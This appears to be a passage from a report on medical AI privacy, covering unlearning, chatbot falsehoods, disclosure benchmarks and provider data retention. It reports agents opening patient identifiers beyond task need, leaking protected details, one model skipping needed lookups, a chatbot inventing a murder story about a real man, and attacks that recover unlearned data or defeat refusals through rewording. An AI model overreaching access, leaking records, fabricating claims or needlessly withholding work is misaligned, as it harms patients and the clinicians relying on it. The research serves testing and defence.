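Unlearning succeeds if nobody can distinguish the result from a model that never saw the data. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training set, F the data to forget and U the unlearning procedure. For every set S of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

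and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. As with differential privacy, smaller values of ε and δ mean a stricter standard. Some methods come with a proof that they meet a standard of this kind, but Bogen and colleagues say that nearly all of these proofs concern older, simpler forms of machine learning.

Without a proof that unlearning removed a person's data, the obvious test is to compare the model with one retrained without that data. Unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining, so testers mostly ask the model questions and check whether the old answers are gone. This can wrongly suggest either that unlearning failed or that it worked. A retrained model might still guess a patient's diagnosis from her medicines, so a correct answer does not prove that unlearning failed.

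A wrong answer does not prove that unlearning worked. Suppose a model has memorised that a phone number ends in 7 and gives that digit a probability of 99%. A model that never saw the number would give each digit about 10%, which is a loss of 2.3. Unlearning may push the probability of 7 down to one in a million, a loss of 13.8. The model will no longer write the right digit, but anyone who can read its probabilities will notice that one digit is far less likely than the others.

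Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) exploited this weakness in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise the details. They then used five unlearning methods to try to remove some of these people's details. After one method, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But by choosing the letter or digit with the lowest probability at each position, the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. The attack requires the model's parameters or full probabilities, which a hospital has for a model it downloaded but an ordinary chatbot user does not.

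### Tests on patient notes

Early benchmarks used non-medical text. TOFU (2024) makes models forget fictional authors, and MUSE (2024) uses news articles and books. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) used clinical text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 8,820 de-identified patient notes from published case reports, along with questions about each patient, then tried to make the model forget between 5% and 25% of the patients. They scored from 0 to 1 how well it forgot those patients and, separately, how well it still answered questions about the others.

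Two of the four methods, RMU and SimNPO, preserved the model but barely removed anything, with forgetting scores below 0.15. KL-Min scored above 0.9 for forgetting but ruined the model, which repeated the same tokens whatever the question. GradDiff, which uses the formula above, kept a usefulness score of about 0.9 while forgetting up to 15% of patients, but collapsed at 20%. Raising the loss is known to risk this kind of collapse, because the loss has no upper limit and training can keep increasing it.

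Davoudi and colleagues also tested the models on questions they had kept out of training. They concluded that deletion removed particular questions and answers, but someone who asked differently could still get the information in the notes. Deleting patients' data also made the models worse at answering questions about other patients with the same disease. In a hospital, a model could therefore give worse answers about heart failure after some heart failure patients had asked for erasure.

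The smallest test removed 441 patients at once, but a hospital would usually receive one request at a time. Removing one patient should do less damage but is harder to verify, since a tester has only one person's record to ask about.

### Further training and compression

Content that unlearning seems to have removed can return when someone changes the model for another reason. For example, companies often compress models to run them on cheaper machines, by storing each parameter with fewer bits. With four bits, a parameter can take only 16 values. If two neighbouring values are 0.10 and 0.20, and unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.12 to 0.14, compression rounds both the old and new values to 0.10, so the change disappears.

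*QUAIL* (2026) reports that compression can restore 80% or more of forgotten knowledge. Khan and Sohel (*DurableUn*, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU, MUSE and a set of biographies. Compression to eight bits did no harm, but compression to four bits brought content back. No method combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression. Personal details may behave differently, because compression recovered little from Hu and colleagues' models. Those models still contained postcodes, however, so passing a compression test is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

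Newer methods do better after four-bit compression. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the model's score for word-for-word memory of the news articles it was meant to forget rose from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100 after compression, and its score for knowledge of their content rose from 19.4 to 28.8. Neither score rose on books.

Further training can also undo unlearning, even if the new data do not contain the removed text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover the removed content after fine-tuning on harmless data, which ideally would not happen with a model retrained without that content. In *BLUR* (2025), all the harmless training data had this effect to some degree, and the effect was stronger when the data overlapped more with the removed text. A hospital that updates its model every year with new discharge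 letters could therefore restore content from the letters it removed, because the new letters resemble them.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used a harsher test, training the models on the removed data again. Models treated with common unlearning methods quickly relearned the data. The paper's own method resisted relearning for longer, but less well than retraining from scratch.

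The best evidence that unlearning can last comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). Its method resisted compression to four bits and further training, including on part of the removed data. The evaluation was strict, counting the worst result over several phrasings of each question. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the test covered five historical topics in English. A patient's record, mixed in with thousands of similar ones, may be harder to isolate than a historical event.

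### If someone kept the old model

Retraining from scratch has a weakness of its own once the first model is public. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assumed that an attacker has the models from before and after the removal, and knows the first half of a removed passage. For each possible next token, the attacker compares the two models' probabilities:

log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

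When w is greater than 1, the formula amplifies information in the old model that is missing from the new one, which is mostly the removed data. The attacker picks the token with the highest q among those that are plausible under the old model.

On the MUSE benchmark with Phi-1.5, a small model, the retrained model alone completed 0.4% of the removed passages exactly, the old model alone completed 10.1%, and the two together completed 22.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the figures were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%. The attack also worked on simulated medical records.

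The retrained model meets any requirement the law could impose on it. The leak comes from the old copy, which a developer cannot recall after publishing it. A hospital that keeps its model in-house can and should delete the old version when it installs the new one.

### Does unlearning satisfy the right to erasure?

Bogen and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" overstates what any method can do. Removing data from a training set and suppressing an output are different goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. For example, a filter may hide a phone number that the model still contains. A model retrained without a man's records may still reveal his health status if a user supplies his age and address and the model has learned from similar people. They doubt that unlearning will ever ensure full legal compliance, but accept that it can help. They want judges and policymakers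 to set reasonable expectations for these imperfect methods.

Hu and colleagues are more hopeful about removing personal details. One person's insurance number reveals nothing about another's, so an auditor knows exactly what should be gone and can measure what remains. The researchers expect removal methods to improve as auditors find better attacks. Their argument is convincing for phone numbers and postcodes, but less so for diagnoses, which a model can infer from other patients' data.

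The man's case is a weaker objection to unlearning under Article 17 than it first appears. The article requires a controller to erase his data, and a guess based on other patients' data is not a copy of his. The guess may still be an unlawful output, but that is a separate complaint, and Bogen and colleagues themselves note that a deletion request may have nothing to do with outputs.

The GDPR also may not require a model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one, since the EDPB's test requires only that the likelihood of extraction be insignificant. But if anyone can download the model, the 97% recovery rate for postcodes suggests that at least some current methods would fail even that test.

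### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

A chatbot can also make false statements that appear nowhere in its training data, which complicates correction. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes OpenAI's argument that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research".

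The second complaint, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. According to noyb's complaint (2025), OpenAI sent him a template reply. OpenAI later told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

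The technology site The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same conversation, which may have influenced the answer, but noyb published only a screenshot of the answer itself. This makes it harder to judge how often such errors occur, but it matters less for the right to correction, since a single false answer about a real person can be inaccurate personal data.

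Neither complaint has led to a decision. Both went to Ireland's regulator, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Irish office mainly does sales and has no real control over the model. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the birth date case as pending and has no entry after January 2025. noyb also lists Holmen's case as pending, with a last entry from June 2025.

### Is blocking an answer a correction?

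OpenAI can argue that a blocked answer contains no false data, so nothing is left to correct. This argument is strongest if the model contains no personal data, as Hamburg's data protection commissioner maintained in 2024. The accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR also allows inaccurate data to be erased instead of corrected. Holmen is much better off with a chatbot that refuses to discuss him than with one that calls him a murderer.

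But Article 16 gives a person the right to have the data corrected, and a refusal does not supply the right birth date. Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. If the model contains the false information, a filter leaves it there. The nearest equivalent to a filter in the GDPR is the restriction of processing in Article 18, under which a controller may store the data but do little else with them. People can ask for restriction if they prefer it to erasure, or while a controller checks whether their data are accurate. Since the law offers restriction while a correction is pending, it is odd to treat a filter as a full correction.

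OpenAI promises less in its form for removing personal data than either article provides. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that it weighs each request against interests such as access to information and does not guarantee that ChatGPT will stop mentioning the person.

Web search is a better remedy in many cases. ChatGPT no longer generates the murder story, and noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to look people up online. A correct source in the prompt can outweigh a false association in the parameters, much as a corrected chart helps a hospital's retrieval system. This remedy is less useful when search is off or the information online is wrong, and a private person may have no page to find.

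Unlearning would not help Holmen much, because the murder story was probably never in the training data, and removing data about him might lead the model to invent more. noyb has asked that OpenAI fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about him. A regulator that ordered this would have to decide how many differently worded questions about him OpenAI must test.

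## Tests of what assistants disclose from the records they are given

A language model can reveal a patient's diagnosis without having memorised any training data. If the diagnosis is in the prompt, the assistant's stored memory or a file that an agent can open, the model may pass it to someone who should not have it. Unlearning and differential privacy do not help, because the assistant needs the record to do its work. Researchers instead test whether the assistant uses the information the task requires and leaves out the rest.

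### Contextual integrity

Most of these tests draw on contextual integrity, a theory that Nissenbaum used in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain why surveillance in public can violate privacy. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes every flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the condition attached to it, such as confidentiality. A flow respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data that a person may properly share with a physician but not with a bank's loan officer.

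HIPAA's minimum necessary rule resembles contextual integrity because both depend on purpose. But Nissenbaum does not equate privacy with sharing as little as possible. A hospital can send a patient's complete file to their new cardiologist without violating contextual integrity. It may not simply send a diagnosis to an employer, even if the employer needs it to plan staffing. HIPAA's list of permitted purposes leads to the same result, so the theory is closer to the Privacy Rule as a whole than to the minimum necessary rule alone.

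Contextual integrity also requires more than ordinary access control, which determines who may open a file. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into logical rules that also consider whom the information is about, how it is transmitted, and what happened before or must happen afterwards. For agents, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) concludes that permission to read data does not include permission to pass it to another service.

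### Requests that would break HIPAA or the GDPR

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, compiled 81 invented requests that would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if the model complied. The largest groups involved disclosing health information without authorisation (16 requests) and sharing more than necessary (13). Others involved misdirected emails, social media posts, unprotected personal devices and staff with no valid reason to see a record.

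The researchers tested 15 models released in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's medical model MedGemma. When the researchers did not mention privacy, the models failed 86.46% of the requests on average, or about 70 of the 81. They then used a system message, which the operator of a service places ahead of the user's request, to tell the models to strictly follow privacy rules, including HIPAA and the GDPR. The average fell to 66.75%, or about 54 requests, but five models, including MedGemma, still failed more than 90%.

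When automated tools reworded the requests that models had resisted, the average rose to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 72.84%.

GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with two physicians on 93% of a sample of 200, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain failure rates this high. The requests told the models to return only the finished text, which could have kept them from warning the user. Without that instruction, the average failure rate with no mention of privacy was still 84%.

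In these failures, the clinic that sends the text breaks HIPAA, not the model that drafts it. A model cannot tell from a prompt whether a doctor's phone is encrypted or whether a recipient works at the hospital, but it could ask or warn the user. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would be useless for referral letters, and the 81 scenarios include no proper requests that would expose this fault. The literature review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) found that assistants in other tests both disclosed information improperly and withheld information they could have shared.

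### Agents that open patient records

An agent chooses which records to open, so it can read more than it needs before it writes anything. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models access to the records of 100 invented patients through three software tools. One tool returned ten identifiers, including the name, birth date and social security number. The other two returned clinical information and laboratory results with the identifiers removed. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, required only those two. The researchers gave each patient unique false identifiers so that they could check whether any appeared in the final answer.

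The system message ranged from no mention of privacy to a formal policy modelled on the minimum necessary rule. Across these settings, DeepSeek V4 Pro opened identifiers it did not need in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. Under the strictest policy, their rates were between 1.3% and 6.7%. GPT-5.5 opened unneeded identifiers in 0.5% of trials when the system message did not mention privacy, and never under the two stricter messages. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened unneeded identifiers, but under the intermediate message it skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required.

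The user's wording mattered even more. The first three models opened unneeded identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved all access, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% after a plain request. A clinic whose staff make plain requests should therefore see much lower rates than the averages.

Under the strictest policy, 48% to 93% of the three models' unneeded lookups left no identifier in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. If the clinic uses a hosted model, the provider normally receives the identifiers even if the doctor never sees them, because whatever a tool returns goes into the model's next prompt.

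Lee and colleagues describe their criterion as stricter than HIPAA, which lets organisations set access by role without reviewing each request, and they do not claim that every unneeded lookup breaks the law. But a clinic that has to limit what it sends to a model company cannot rely on the doctor's role alone, because the company is a separate recipient.

Agents can also collect more records of the right kind than a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), which also tests what agents acquire, has a category for records from outside the period the task concerns. For instance, an agent that needs a patient's latest kidney result might download ten years of results.

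### Agents that work across mail, documents and calendars

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether office agents pass on what they read. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email telling a manager where each job candidate stands. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra found a note about an applicant's 2017 criminal record and included it in the email.

The benchmark has 936 such tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Google Docs, Slack and a calendar. The researchers tested 12 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, but the agents differed greatly in how often they leaked at least one protected detail. The table gives results for six of the agents.

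| Model | Software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

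The same model leaked more in one program than in another, so a hospital should test the whole product it intends to buy. It should also run each test several times, because a product that leaks nothing in one run may still leak in the next.

These rates are much higher than a hospital should expect in ordinary work. The researchers kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something, and they did not show the agents the privacy rules. They also had a model reword the instructions to invite oversharing, for example by asking for a complete, self-contained briefing, although doctors do ask for complete summaries. The results are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often they will leak information.

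On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of social security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. They also broke HIPAA and the GDPR's Article 9 on special category data less often than the GDPR's general provisions. These lower rates are only partly reassuring for health care, because ordinary details can reveal an illness. A calendar entry for an oncology appointment contains no diagnosis, yet the EU Court of Justice's ruling on pharmacy orders suggests that it would be health data. Among the 11 applications that the agents drew information from, the calendar had the highest average leakage rate.

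### Stored memory

Memory lets an assistant use information from one conversation in another, where it may not belong. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten fictional people, each with about 147 stored facts. Models wrote messages on their behalf to recipients such as landlords, doctors and banks. Each fact was necessary for some messages and inappropriate for others. In two of the failures, models mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medicine to a university's financial aid office and a withheld $3,500 bonus to an emergency room.

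Each model attempted every task five times, and the researchers counted a fact as leaked if the model revealed it even once where it did not belong, across all of a person's tasks. GPT-4o leaked the smallest share of facts (14.8%) and Qwen-3 32B the largest (69.1%). GPT-4o also included only 44% of the facts that its messages needed, the lowest share of any model.

Small risks add up under this measure. If a model reveals a fact with probability p each time, the chance of at least one leak in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance after 40 attempts is about 33%. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. Leaks also increased as the researchers added facts that did not belong in the messages. Instructing GPT-5 to share only the minimum reduced leaks but also made it leave out necessary facts.

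In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), seven participants welcomed an assistant's memory because they did not have to explain their disability or other facts about their body again. But the assistant also brought up some information in settings that participants had deliberately kept separate. One participant, who does research for clients, found that the assistant had started to treat a client's affairs as the participant's own. If a doctor asked about patients from a personal account, an assistant could likewise mistake the patients' details for the doctor's own.

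Users may not know what they have stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents with memory, considers people who paste in a document or email for an immediate task without expecting the assistant to remember it. In a clinic, the document might be a referral letter.

Fine-tuning can make the problem worse even if the new training data are harmless. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer stored details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A hospital should therefore repeat its disclosure tests after fine-tuning its assistant.

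### What invented patients and tasks leave open

A hospital cannot use these experiments to estimate how many improper disclosures to expect, because the patients and tasks are invented. Some features of the tests, such as the instructions in AgentCIScope that invite oversharing, make leaks more likely than in practice. Others may make them less likely. For example, Lee and colleagues could put identifiers behind a separate tool, whereas a real clinical note mixes the patient's name, a relative's phone number and the diagnosis in the same paragraph.

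Language models also helped to decide what counted as a leak. For both AgentCIScope and CIMemories, a model judged cases as three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. This excludes disputed cases, which a hospital would find hardest. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites research showing that people often disagree about what violates privacy. A human checker agreed with 94.3% of a sample of the details that AgentCIScope treated as protected. Among the exceptions, the checker thought hotel staff could properly learn some of a guest's preferences.

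Most tests also judge one task at a time. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports finding no earlier privacy benchmark that follows one agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment, which is how a clinic's assistant would work every day. A hospital that wants to know its assistant's disclosure rate has to examine its own logs.

### Limits outside the model

The tests show that instructions are unreliable, even if their failure rates are unrealistic. In the 2025 study, the models failed two thirds of the requests even when a system message named both laws. A model processes an instruction as more text, and a user's next sentence may override it. A prompt that tells an agent not to open a file does not count as access control under HIPAA if the agent's account can still open it. The GDPR's duties of minimisation and security support the same conclusion, so the software that supplies the model's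 data has to set the limits.

The simplest way to limit disclosure is to withhold data that the task does not need. If the Lyon hospital's software deletes the daughter's phone number before it builds the prompt, the model cannot repeat the number. An agent that checks drug interactions needs medicines and laboratory results, so the clinic can deny it access to the identifier tool. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an earlier defence, AirGapAgent, that likewise restricts an agent to data relevant to its task. Withholding data also limits what an agent can disclose if hostile text in a document redirects it, because it cannot send data it never received.

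If the software cannot determine in advance what a task needs, it can check each lookup before carrying it out. Lee and colleagues tested such checks on 5,188 lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed under the strictest policy. When the same model reviewed its own proposals, it allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary lookups and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside reviewer, allowed none of the unnecessary lookups and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. Both reviewers used the same definition of necessity that the researchers used to label the tasks, so a hospital without such a clear definition should expect more errors. Using a reviewer from another company also sends the request to that company, which becomes another business associate if the request contains PHI.

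An agent may properly read a record and then email it to the wrong person, so its ability to send messages needs a separate limit. A hospital could let a referral agent write only to addresses in the hospital's directory and have a person approve any other recipient. Memory should be off by default for patient work, or separate for each patient.

Lee and colleagues also recommend logging every lookup with its purpose, so that auditors can find lookups that don't show up in any answer. They want staff to be able to override a refusal if they record a reason, because people who can't override it may look for a way around it.

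## What hosted model services do with prompts and records

A hospital can limit what its assistant reads and where it sends messages, but every prompt to a hosted model still goes to the company that runs the model. That company may keep a copy for a day, a month or several years, depending on the product, the contract and the account settings. Several providers changed their terms in 2026.

### The terms in late 2026

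OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise business customers not to train models on their prompts and answers without permission. This has been the default for OpenAI's API since March 2023. Microsoft also says that OpenAI cannot see prompts sent to the OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's cloud.

The table compares the four companies' developer services with a model that a hospital downloads. The Claude terms come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and the Gemini terms come mainly from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Microsoft's page, last revised in October 2025, gives no retention period, so the 30-day figure comes from a Microsoft employee's forum answer, Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. The information on whether Google and Microsoft offer a BAA comes from the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

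| Service | BAA | Default retention of prompts | What can remain under zero retention | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Yes | Up to 30 days; some features keep data until the customer deletes them | Suspected child abuse images; caches for up to 24 hours | Anywhere, unless the customer chooses a region |
| Claude API | Yes | 30 days under the standard setting | Flagged content for up to 2 years; safety scores | Depends on a setting in each request |
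| Gemini on Google Cloud | Yes | Caches for up to 24 hours; flagged prompts for up to 90 days, for some customers | Search queries for 3 days and map requests for 30, if the customer uses those features | The chosen region, or anywhere through the global endpoint |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Yes | A sample of suspicious prompts, for up to 30 days | Conversation history, if the customer uses features that store it | The chosen geography, the EU, or anywhere, by type of deployment |
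| Downloaded model on site | None needed with the developer | The hospital decides | Whatever the hospital's software stores | At the hospital |

### What a BAA leaves out

A BAA with a company does not cover all of that company's products. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians, ChatGPT Enterprise with a "regulated workspace", the API with modified retention settings, and versions for the US government. According to its help page, OpenAI offers no BAA for ChatGPT Business. Anthropic signs BAAs for its HIPAA-ready API and Enterprise plan but not for its Free, Pro and Max subscriptions, so a doctor who pays for a personal account has no more protection under HIPAA than one who uses the free version.

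Some features of a covered product also fall outside the agreement. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the "improved memory" feature, which draws on a user's past chats, is off by default. An administrator can turn it on, but staff must then keep PHI out of it. Anthropic's BAA does not cover data that Claude sends to outside services through connectors, such as Gmail and Google Drive. It also excludes the interfaces for uploading files and for processing large batches of requests.

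Anthropic's API rejects most requests in which a HIPAA-enabled customer uses a feature excluded from the business associate agreement (BAA). It accepts a few, including requests with the browser tool, so a request that works may not be covered by the BAA. The safest policy for a clinic is to turn off every excluded feature centrally, because doctors can't be expected to remember the list during a shift.

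Anthropic's pages are inconsistent on whether a BAA with Anthropic can cover Claude in Microsoft Foundry. The API documentation says it can, while *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* says the agreement does not apply to services bought through another cloud company. A clinic that wants this set-up should make sure its contract specifies whether a BAA covers it.

A BAA's wording can also shift work back to the clinic. In version 111124 of OpenAI's standard agreement, apparently from November 2024, both parties agree that all the PHI the customer sends is the minimum necessary. If the Ohio clinic sends whole charts for short summaries, it may still break HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, despite having agreed that it sends only the minimum.

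The agreement also states that OpenAI holds no designated record set, and it only requires OpenAI to forward patients' requests for access or correction. Those terms suit a service that doesn't store prompts or responses. But OpenAI's list of covered services now includes hosted document stores and saved conversations. If a clinic uses those to make decisions about a patient, they probably meet the regulation's definition of a designated record set whatever the parties agreed, so the clinic has to be able to retrieve the records itself.

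The 2024 agreement requires OpenAI to report breaches "promptly" but does not specify a number of days. It caps OpenAI's total liability at $1 million or three times the customer's payments over the previous year, whichever is higher. For a clinic that pays $24,000 a year and loses 20,000 patients' letters in a breach, the cap would be $1 million, or $50 per patient. A small clinic that accepts the standard agreement online cannot negotiate better terms, though a large hospital system may be able to.

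### Thirty days, zero days and the exceptions

Providers keep prompts mainly to detect misuse. If the Ohio clinic summarises 200 letters a day and its provider keeps each for 30 days, the provider holds about 6,000 letters at any time. HIPAA allows this if the BAA covers the service and the provider protects the letters. Anthropic tells customers who use its HIPAA-ready API that they do not also need zero data retention.

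Zero data retention removes most of these copies, but the provider usually has to approve the customer first. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse and keeps any that its software flags for manual review, even under zero retention. The software could mistakenly flag a paediatrician's photograph of a rash. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and, according to its privacy centre, the safety scores attached to them for up to seven. A hospital may trigger such software more often than an accounting firm because its staff regularly discuss overdoses, poisons and infectious diseases.

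In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. No employee can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it when software flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

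Many customers objected to the data retention requirement. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and regulated companies could not adopt them because storing the data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The claim about the GDPR is too broad as a general statement. The regulation does not ban a 30-day log, but it requires a legal basis for the log and a reason to keep it for 30 days.

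The harder problem for the Lyon hospital is that the provider looks like a controller for the monitoring, because it decides to keep the letters, chooses how long to keep them and uses them to protect its own service. As with training, the provider probably could not rely on the Article 9 exception for medical care.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since designed systems that watch for misuse without holding the prompts themselves. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic followed in September with Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Both work in roughly the same way:

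1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls, such as its own cloud account.
2. The provider's software analyses related requests together.
3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate.
4. OpenAI itself receives only the category and severity of the alert. Anthropic says that its system requires no review by its employees.

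The Stack notes that Anthropic's customers still have to store the data. With "zero retention" in these systems, the provider keeps nothing, and the hospital has another collection of patient data to encrypt, restrict and eventually delete. That is an improvement for a hospital with a competent security team, but a small practice might reasonably prefer that the provider hold the letters for 30 days.

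Willing's headline overstates the change, because Anthropic still requires 30-day retention on these models for customers that are outside the new system and have no special authorisation. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice.

Customers who buy a model through a cloud company can still have their prompts logged. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days with Claude Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Some customers can get an exemption if the model's developer approves it. For its ordinary Gemini models, Google may log flagged prompts for up to 90 days, but not for customers with a negotiated master agreement. A hospital that signed up online and a hospital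 group with a negotiated master agreement can therefore use the same Gemini model on different logging terms.

### The copies people overlook

When several prompts begin with the same text, such as a patient's chart, the provider can cache the model's intermediate calculations for that text and reuse them. The cached numbers are computed from the chart, though they are not readable as text. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, even under zero retention. Anthropic holds them only in memory. Google holds them in memory too, but for some models it writes them to disk when memory runs out, unless the customer turns this off.

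A document store that OpenAI hosts for retrieval keeps its contents until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them from its servers within 30 days. OpenAI's BAA covers these stores, but they are not eligible for zero retention. Anthropic's web fetch tool is eligible for zero retention but excluded from the BAA, so a clinic has to check both for each feature it uses.

Patient data can end up in a schema, the template a developer gives a model to specify which fields its answer must have. Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours without the protection it gives to prompts, and warns customers to keep PHI out of them. A developer who listed the names of today's patients as the permitted values of a field would break that rule, probably without noticing.

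Connected tools send data to companies that the model provider's BAA does not cover. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside software. If the Ohio clinic's assistant checks a patient's insurance through an MCP server, the server's operator receives the patient's details under its own terms. The clinic needs a separate agreement with the operator if the operator handles PHI on the clinic's behalf.

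Search is also a connected tool, and a question about drinking, heart failure and a named medicine may become a search query that reveals a good deal about one patient. Google Cloud keeps queries to its search feature for three days, and customers cannot turn that off, though Google recommends a different search product for those who need zero retention. ChatGPT's HIPAA-eligible workspaces use OpenAI's own index and send no queries to outside search companies. OpenAI's BAA for its API does not cover live web search.

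Developers also record full prompts and answers, in logs called traces, to find out why an assistant made a mistake. Google's tracing feature is off by default and writes to a database in the customer's account. Customers of Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant for office tasks, can export records to their own monitoring software, and these records include the content of sessions unless the customer changes the setting. If an outside company runs that software, the company also has a copy. Dhiman recommends naming such stores in the breach response plan and including them in rehearsals.

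Audit logs, by contrast, are records the clinic wants kept. Anthropic keeps its feed of account activity for six years, but for customers with HIPAA readiness it keeps transcripts of sessions on staff computers for only 30 days. If a clinic learned in March that an employee had looked up a neighbour in January, the transcript would be gone unless the clinic had exported it. OpenAI offers audit logs with ChatGPT for Healthcare.

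### Where the text goes

A provider may store data in one place and run the model in another. OpenAI lets approved customers choose Europe for both, and charges them 10% more for newer models. If a customer chooses the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan, OpenAI stores the content there but may run the model elsewhere. Account details, usage statistics and support requests can leave whichever region the customer chooses, so a patient's letter pasted into a support ticket could leave it too.

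Microsoft offers three types of deployment. The standard type processes data in the customer's chosen geography, "DataZone" can process an EU customer's data in any EU country, and "Global" can process data in any country where Microsoft runs the model. All three store data in the chosen geography. For deployments in the European Economic Area, the employees who review flagged prompts also work there. SRILAKSHMI C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's forum, cautions that the company's data protection terms generally do not fully cover preview versions of services.

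More companies may handle a customer's data than the customer expects. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, another American company, to decrypt requests that arrive at its European and American addresses. Anthropic is the data processor for its own API and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, one with Google as the processor and one with Anthropic. Google also requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their stored prompts with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, although Anthropic says that the data stay in Google's cloud. Both statements can be true if Anthropic examines the data there, but a hospital that chose Google to avoid involving Anthropic should ask how the sharing works.

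### European hosting and American law

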